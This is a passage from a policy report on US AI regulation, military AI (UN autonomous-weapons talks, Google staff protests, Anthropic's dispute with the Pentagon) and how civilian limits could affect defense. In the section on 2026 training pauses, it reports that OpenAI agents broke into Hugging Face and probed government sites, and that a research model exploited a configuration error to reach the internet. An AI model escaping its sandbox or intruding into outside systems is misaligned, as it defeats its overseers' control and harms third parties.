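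The administration has tried to turn the argument into law by overriding the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace laws like Colorado's. None of these is a statute, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws. At the end of November no court had ruled on the government's theory.

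Congress is moving away from fully overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding new duties for the largest developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

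Instead of a federal law, the administration has a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29, 2026. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It does not limit any product. It may benefit the companies mainly by giving Congress a reason to delay legislation.

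It is unclear how far the China argument has protected consumer products. The best evidence that federal pressure works is Colorado, which weakened its AI law while the Justice Department was suing. But the lawsuit may only have hastened the change, because the industry had fought the law from the start and legislators had already postponed it.

Voters seem largely unpersuaded by appeals to competition with China. In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The question as Gold quotes it did not mention China, and mentioning it might have lowered the figure. But Trump spent months citing China in defense of data centers, and opposition to them grew.

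Federal exceptions also suggest that the argument has limits. Executive Order 14365 told officials drafting a national law not to override state rules on child safety or most state rules on data centers. Trump had earlier signed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove sexual images of people, including AI fakes, posted without their consent. It is hard to claim that a companion chatbot or a hiring program helps the country keep up with China. The argument is stronger for data centers, though industry officials told the Associated Press that U.S. data centers are still used mainly for ordinary cloud computing.

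States have more power to resist data centers than any other part of AI. Governors who object to them over electricity prices, water and land are relying on the same traditional state powers that let California bar new reactors.

Competition with China can also justify restrictions on companies. Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers abroad, although only Congress can impose one. Leaders of both parties in the House want the annual defense bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia would lose customers if it did.

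The argument has helped the industry most in Congress, which has passed no general law on AI products. The new Democratic majorities, which will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, may try to pass one. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any federal limit that Trump opposes will need a good number of Republican votes.

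## What have efforts to restrain military AI achieved?

Civilian AI laws mostly don't apply to armies, so people who want to limit military AI have tried other means. Campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, Google employees have protested their company's military contracts, and one large supplier, Anthropic, refused two uses the Pentagon wanted. By early December 2026 the campaigners had a promise of two more years of talks, and the Pentagon had found other suppliers each time a company dropped out. None of these efforts is known to have ended a military AI program.

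### The talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The laws of war already require any attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

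Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, has demanded binding rules since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Most talks on such rules have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. This veto helps the governments that are building the weapons, whereas veto points helped the opponents of American reactors. The members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, when no army yet depended on them.

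In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) responded the next month by agreeing to more discussions, with a report due at a review conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described that agreement as the lowest common denominator.

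Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, has passed four resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
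| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate rules |

The number of supporters has barely changed, but they now support a stronger request. The opponents matter more. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined it in voting no in October 2026, and that North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo soon afterward. China abstained. It says it favors a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, but a French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls that position deliberately ambiguous.

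In 2025 the United States also opposed a general UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the text was a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance. That December the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The three Western countries had promised such control in 2022, so they evidently objected to something other than the principle.

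In early September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A month later the United States proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement.

The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organizers to cancel some formal meetings. On November 21, the delegates agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

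Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years." The campaigners got more than the American proposal would have given them. But the agreement resembles the House's nuclear freeze resolution, which gained votes as it became vaguer. The United States and Russia can take part in the new talks without giving up any weapons.

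The wording under discussion may not require much of the Pentagon either. A draft from earlier in 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive dates from 2012, a year before Stop Killer Robots began its campaign, so the coalition can't take credit for it. The word "control" would be a gain for campaigners, because American diplomats have long preferred "judgment" alone.

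Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could probably get a stronger treaty that way, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Members can also leave, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

A treaty would also leave out much of the military AI already in use. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves the strike. Maven is the best-known example of such software.

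### Google's employees

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Fortune (2018) described a second petition, aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, from workers who thought that technology companies "should not be in the business of war." That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

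This was a real concession by Google, but the project continued under other contractors, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built what is now the Maven Smart System. Google's restraint did not last. The company won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022, and it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

The dispute returned in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. About 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The employees argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only if it rejected all classified work, because it would not be able to see how the military used its models.

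Google signed the agreement anyway. It allows "any lawful government purpose" but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control." Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, doubted that these limits meant much. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, he says Google seems to have no right to veto a use and little ability to see how the Pentagon uses its AI.

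On October 21, 2026, the BBC reported the resignations of Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had left in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned over the contracts. The contracts remained in place, and Google told the BBC that it reviews government contracts under its AI principles and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

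Fortune (2026) noted that Google's leadership had "dug in its heels" this time. Competition is probably one reason. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so refusing would have lost Google business without keeping AI off the classified networks. The protest was also much smaller. About a seventh as many employees signed as in 2018, even though the workforce of Google's parent company had more than doubled.

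Quitting hurts a company only if it needs the people who leave. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who tried to end Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten stars might be enough. This is one person's untested guess. Only a few of the people who resigned over the Pentagon deal have spoken publicly.

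### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was willing to do military work. The Pentagon began using its model, Claude, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

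In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion, on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

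The government reacted far more strongly than a customer changing suppliers would. Between February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. They also designated it a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind that label largely to counter foreign spying and sabotage. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to Common Dreams.

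Anthropic refused on the grounds that a lawful use could still be dangerous. Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" partly because American law permits some mass surveillance, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). For example, an agency can buy data about Americans from companies, and AI could combine these purchases into detailed profiles. Amodei also argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) raises both concerns but warns that a company's "red lines" are mostly signaling unless enforceable contracts and technical safeguards back them up.

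The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused a request during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, put the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thought the military needed certainty from a supplier it relied on.

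That argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it less clearly justifies banning contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defense. The government also seemed unsure how dangerous Anthropic was, since the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March. On August 27 she ruled for the company, calling the record supporting the government's case "slim." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found the designation invalid under one of the two laws and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

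The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The same court was similarly cautious in 1976, when it let the Navy keep building the Trident base.

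On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the 2018 law covers a supplier whose product might fail the military, even if the supplier means no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that this doesn't contradict Lin's reading that the other law requires a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required a bad motive. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

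On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it, which they called "conclusion first and justification later", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

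By then the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Nobody outside the government can check that figure, which describes how the work was divided among suppliers, not how much there was. The department slightly missed its own 180-day deadline, which ran out on about September 2. The military therefore spent more than half a year switching suppliers because one refused, but it still had the technology.

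The nuclear freeze has no close equivalent to Anthropic's refusal, because the government owned the warhead factories. But companies ran them under contract, and one gave up the work under pressure. From 1986 the American campaign group INFACT organized a boycott of General Electric, which made warhead parts at a federal plant in Florida. General Electric left the plant in 1992 and soon sold its aerospace business. Martin Marietta took over both, and the plant kept making warhead parts for another two years.

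Anthropic's example may have influenced what other suppliers asked for. Google's contract mentions the two uses that Anthropic had refused, as did the agreement OpenAI announced just after the deadline passed. But the limit on weapons in Google's contract does not apply where there is "appropriate" human oversight, and the Pentagon's own directive already required something similar, so the main change was in the wording.

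### More suppliers, faster targeting

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the idea because America's adversaries would not stop. Michael took the same position in September 2026. When a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone, he dismissed this as "fear of data centers, fear of change". He said the Pentagon needed to use software "in an unconstrained way" and that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms.

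Spending grew between those two statements. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia can now deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Derricke Dennis, writing for Military.com.

American forces reportedly used Maven, with Claude as one of its components, to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The war began within days of the government's first measures against Anthropic, so the military was relying on a product its own leaders had just ordered it to remove. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports that link American military AI in Iran to serious civilian harm. Those reports are hard to confirm because public information rarely shows how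 much a person or a program contributed to a particular strike.

A human still approves the targets that Maven suggests, but speed can make the approval a formality. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, told the BBC that nobody can meaningfully check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven when Google's employees protested, questioned whether the Pentagon was adopting AI too fast to test it properly. Cameron Chell, whose company supplies military drones, told Military.com that stronger safeguards would mean slower progress against adversaries who are moving as fast as they can.

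The clearest resemblance to the nuclear freeze campaign is that procurement has continued despite opposition. The administration's language differs most clearly. Reagan softened his language and offered talks under pressure from the freeze campaign, whereas Trump's officials, at the UN and in their contracts, have moved away from limits that earlier American governments accepted. The freeze campaign also helped to cut the MX missile force, while opponents of military AI have achieved no comparable cut.

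### What the public thinks

Most people polled about military AI dislike it. In a 28-country Ipsos survey that Stop Killer Robots commissioned at the end of 2020, 61 percent of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported it. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, a slight majority of Americans opposed AI target selection, somewhat fewer than opposed a local data center. That gap is too small to explain why local governments have passed hundreds of moratoria on data centers while the Pentagon's contracts have gone ahead.

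Some opposition to military AI may also be weak. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would protect American soldiers better than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. The nuclear freeze had a similar weakness, as its narrow win in California suggested.

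Military AI is also easy to overlook. People who live near a data center can see it, and they blame it for their electricity bills. A model on a classified network is out of public view, and even the company that made it may not know how the military is using it. People sometimes react when a contract becomes news. Some users reportedly boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. OpenAI could lose customers over the boycott, but it gave those users no say over what the Pentagon bought.

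Lack of attention is probably the larger part of the explanation, though polls that ask only whether people approve can't prove it. In early 1982 many Americans had never heard of the nuclear freeze campaign, yet within months it had turned majority support for a freeze into ballot questions and votes in Congress. A similar majority agrees with opponents of military AI about target selection, but those opponents have focused on diplomats and employers, who don't need the public's votes.

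## Could military AI advance if civilian AI were held back?

Opponents have had little direct effect on the Pentagon's AI contracts, but they might still affect military AI through the companies that supply it. The government owned the warhead factories and was their only customer. Apart from some tritium after 2003, the factories needed nothing from commercial power stations and could have kept working if every station had closed. Military AI, by contrast, is mostly adapted from frontier models that private firms built to sell to businesses and the public. If those sales shrank, the armed forces would eventually have less to adapt.

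Whether military AI could advance depends largely on what the public manages to restrict. A ban on one consumer product would barely affect the military. A limit on AI training, or a collapse in investment, would probably slow military AI within a few years unless the government paid far more for AI than it does now.

### What the military gets from civilian AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works repeatedly note that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite such differences, because learning that something in the nuclear record won't carry over to AI is itself a lesson. The insulation of weapons programs may be an example. The works she reviewed offer little direct help with that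 question. She sorts them into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and has no category for public opposition.

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, comes closer. Her paper, for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, warns defense officials not to rely on the exemptions in civilian AI laws, because the boundaries are "porous" when a technology is dual use. She describes three ways in which civilian rules could get through:

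- They can change the market from which armed forces buy, for example if an antitrust ruling breaks up a supplier.
- Courts can interpret them in ways that restrict a defense agency's work away from the battlefield, such as domestic counterterrorism.
- They can add costs or security risks, for example if a public register lists the commercial model underneath a secret system.

PrimerAI, a company that sells AI to defense and intelligence agencies, sponsored the paper, and companies like it would gain if defense officials lobbied against strict civilian rules. Cheverton also describes possible effects without measuring any that have occurred. But it is hard to dispute her basic point that a rule on general-purpose models can change what the military can buy even if military use is exempt.

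Money is probably the most important thing that civilian and military AI share. AI companies pay for training with revenue and with money from investors who expect future sales. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The Pentagon contract it had lost earlier that year was worth $200 million. Military contracts of that size could not support a company whose valuation depends on future civilian sales. However, a rule against a civilian product would affect the military only if the market for that product were large. A ban on companion chatbots, for example, would cost a firm that sells mainly to businesses almost nothing.

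Chip development also depends on civilian demand. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, largely for Minuteman missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. Today the armed forces are a minor customer, and commercial buyers pay for each new generation of AI chips. If those buyers cut back, the military might benefit at first because chips would be cheaper and easier to get. The chips it had already installed would also keep working for years. But manufacturers would have less reason to design better ones, which would hurt the military later.

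Limits on data centers would work in nearly the opposite order. The Pentagon's classified systems run on separate computers, and companies have already installed many of them, so a moratorium on new data centers wouldn't shut those down. It would make computing scarce, and companies would have to divide what they had among training, paying customers and the government. The government would probably get a favorable share. But if companies used less of their computing for training, the next models would arrive later for everyone.

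How researchers would respond is harder to predict. AI researchers can choose where to work, unlike the physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratories, who could not legally do the same work anywhere else. Cheverton notes that civilian rules may affect which problems AI researchers want to work on. A commercial slump would put many of them out of work, which could help the government hire them. It would still have to raise federal salaries, which are far below what the leading companies pay, and some of the people who resigned from Google over military contracts would presumably refuse to join.

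Companies also learn from mass use. Hundreds of millions of people find mistakes and try things that no tester thought of, and a classified network has too few users to replace them. But the military could probably do without this input more easily than any other. Ordinary chatbot conversations teach a model nothing about reading radar images, for which the armed forces have their own data. Companies also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This method doesn't need public users when software can check the answers, as it can for mathematics and much programming.

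### Could the Pentagon replace the money?

In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. SIPRI (2026) puts all American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total. Dividing one by the other gives:

725 ÷ 954 ≈ 0.76, or about 76 percent

To replace that investment without a bigger budget, the United States would have to cut three-quarters of its military spending on everything else, including soldiers, fuel, ships and nuclear weapons. If Congress added the money instead, military spending would rise to nearly $1.7 trillion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's prices. The four companies planned to invest that much roughly every two and a half weeks.

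However, a military-only program would cost much less than $725 billion a year. That figure includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centers in other countries. Much of the AI share is spent running models for hundreds of millions of customers, while the American armed forces have only a few million people. The companies duplicate one another's work, whereas a government might be content with one or two leading models. It could also rent or buy existing data centers.

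Nobody outside the companies knows what fraction of the money a military program would need. A tenth would be $72.5 billion a year, which is about 8 percent of military spending and less than the $95 billion a year that CBO projects for nuclear forces. A quarter would be about $181 billion, which is 19 percent of military spending and nearly twice the projected nuclear budget.

The comparison also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, and because it covers only capital spending, it leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity. Companies hope to earn their investment back from customers, whereas the government would recover very little and would have to keep replacing chips that become outdated within a few years. A military program at the frontier looks affordable for a country that already pays for a nuclear arsenal, but it would be a new expense of a similar size, and Congress would have to approve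 it every year.

### Banning a use or stopping the training

When Illinois banned AI therapy, companies kept the underlying models and could sell them for other purposes. Most restrictions on AI products likewise ban a particular use without removing the model, so soldiers and intelligence analysts can still use it.

In June 2026 the US government kept two companies' newest models from the public without stopping their development. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its frontier models, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone in response. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first offered it to a small group of vetted partners. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6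 behind closed doors* reports both cases. It also describes an executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before vetted partners get it.

Officials imposed these limits because they feared cyberattacks and other security threats, not because voters demanded them. OpenAI didn't name its partners, so it is unclear whether any were military. But the episode shows that a government can hold a model back from the public and still use it.

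A limit on training is different because it affects every later user. New proposals are moving toward such limits. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 California unveiled a plan that includes emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train its own successors. Such rules would apply while a company is building a model, before anyone knows which customers will use it.

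An exemption would not easily solve the military's problem. A company that trained a model only for armies could qualify for the EU's exemption, but it would have no civilian customers to help pay for the training. Exempting all dual-use models would preserve the military's supply but leave very little for the law to restrict.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated AI research became dangerous enough, the government should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to spreading the AI that already exists. This is nearly the reverse of a product ban, since consumers would keep their products while frontier development slowed. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, also fear that a backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.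 That worry is reasonable, because such a ban would block computers for running harmless models as well as those for training dangerous ones.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

AI companies have briefly paused some training on their own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused runs in its research computing clusters that used its frontier models and could execute code. According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models "intended for deployment" and put its largest planned run on hold.

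OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes the pause as the company's second in three months. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming on October 1, OpenAI barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

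Both companies defined these pauses by the kind of work and its risk, not by customer. It is unclear whether any training meant for government customers also stopped. Models already in service kept running. The Gulf technology site tbreak noted that the August pause covered only training, so OpenAI's customers in the United Arab Emirates could still use its older models. The Pentagon also uses finished models, and there is no sign that it lost access to any.

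The pauses were short. By November 19, OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195* (2026). The safeguards may matter for longer, because OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. If the Pentagon buys models from that research, it will also face the delays and probably bear some of the cost.

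### Army land and government orders

A government that wanted military AI to continue through a civilian retreat could start by providing land for data centers. In March 2026 the US Army chose two investment-backed developers to build very large commercial data centers on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Jamison 2026, *Army Selects Carlyle, CyrusOne for Hyperscale Data Center Projects on Military Installations*). The developers pay for construction and run the buildings, and the Army gets access to computing power in return for the land. The Army relies on an existing law for leasing military property and on a 2025 executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers.

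In November the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, in nine states. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years and that bids close on January 18, 2027. The Army prefers proposals that pair a data center with a power plant and will reject plans for a data center alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must supply their own electricity and be able to run the base for 14 days if the public grid fails. The backup power gives the Army a military reason for the deal, and requiring developers to supply their own electricity addresses a common complaint that data centers raise the neighbors' bills.

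Counties generally cannot zone federal land, so opponents usually cannot block these projects through local zoning, one of the methods they have used most. Private tenants may still need state environmental permits. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* reports that one possible site at Fort Hood, Texas, is within half a mile of homes and businesses. The Army has asked bidders to assess local sentiment and any opposition. Shortly before the November offer, the group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause in data center construction on public land.

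The Army's plan also depends on the civilian market. Carlyle and CyrusOne are spending their own money because they expect commercial tenants. If demand for AI collapsed, they would have little reason to build, even though using federal land gets around local opposition.

The government could become a bigger customer itself, but its present orders are small by the industry's standards. The upper limit on the Army's Maven contract, nearly $1.3 billion over several years, is less than the four large companies planned to invest in a day. Steady military orders can keep a specialized industry in business, as they did for the Navy's reactor suppliers during three decades in which utilities ordered nothing. But a submarine reactor can stay in service for decades, while an AI model may fall behind a rival's within months, so AI orders would have to be much larger and more frequent.

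The government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The act also allows loans and guaranteed purchases to expand production. A 2023 order by President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump later revoked it. Priority for defense orders would help most during a shortage of chips or data centers, and would do little in a slump, when companies would welcome any order. No court has decided whether a president could use the act to force a company to train a model.

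### A state-run project

The government could also build frontier models itself, as it built the bomb. The nearest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, a program that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department runs it with 17 national laboratories, and the NNSA takes part. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* cites a UPI report that compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and gave its budget as $1 billion, half of it from Japan. The four companies planned to invest 725 times as much, so the budget alone makes the comparison look strained. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies of this kind are leading AI policy astray.

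The main argument for a state project is that if the best systems give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage, a country must own one or depend on whoever does. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) applies this argument to American allies, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June as a side effect of the American order. He has long doubted its assumptions, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing. He also thinks that middle-sized countries aren't set up to compete at the frontier, which leaves the United States and China as the most likely places for a state project.

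A state laboratory would not need customers, so a backlash against consumer AI could not bankrupt it. The laboratory could also withhold a dangerous model without losing sales. If it replaced the private companies, it would end the race among them, and the people running it might spend more time on safety.

State ownership would not by itself separate AI companies from the armed forces, though some people want it as a way to restrain AI. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman urges the American left to seize the AI companies, which he calls "a deeply dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself within the Security State". But the government owned every warhead factory, and that is a large part of why opponents found them so hard to stop.

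Another objection to a military AI project is that secrecy can hide harm. Hanford's managers concealed its releases of radioactive iodine for about forty years. Secrecy also didn't protect the Manhattan Project very well from Soviet spies. According to Hatz's summary of his work, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the spying at Los Alamos that rivals would stay close behind even a heavily guarded AI project. That would leave its scientists little time for safety research. A project run by the president would also put the most capable AI under one person's control, and Leicht already considers the current administration too volatile for allies to rely on.

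The price of a state takeover of AI companies depends a lot on timing. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth more in November 2026 than the country's annual military spending. A backlash severe enough to ruin the companies would make them much cheaper to buy, and the same conditions would make the military want a takeover. The president may also need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel industry during the Korean War without it.

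### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Conditions | Effect on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only products limited | Laws restrict particular uses, while training and most business sales continue | Little or no delay |
| Both slowed | Limits reach training or most new data centers, or investors withdraw, and the government doesn't fill the gap | Existing models stay in use, and new ones come later |
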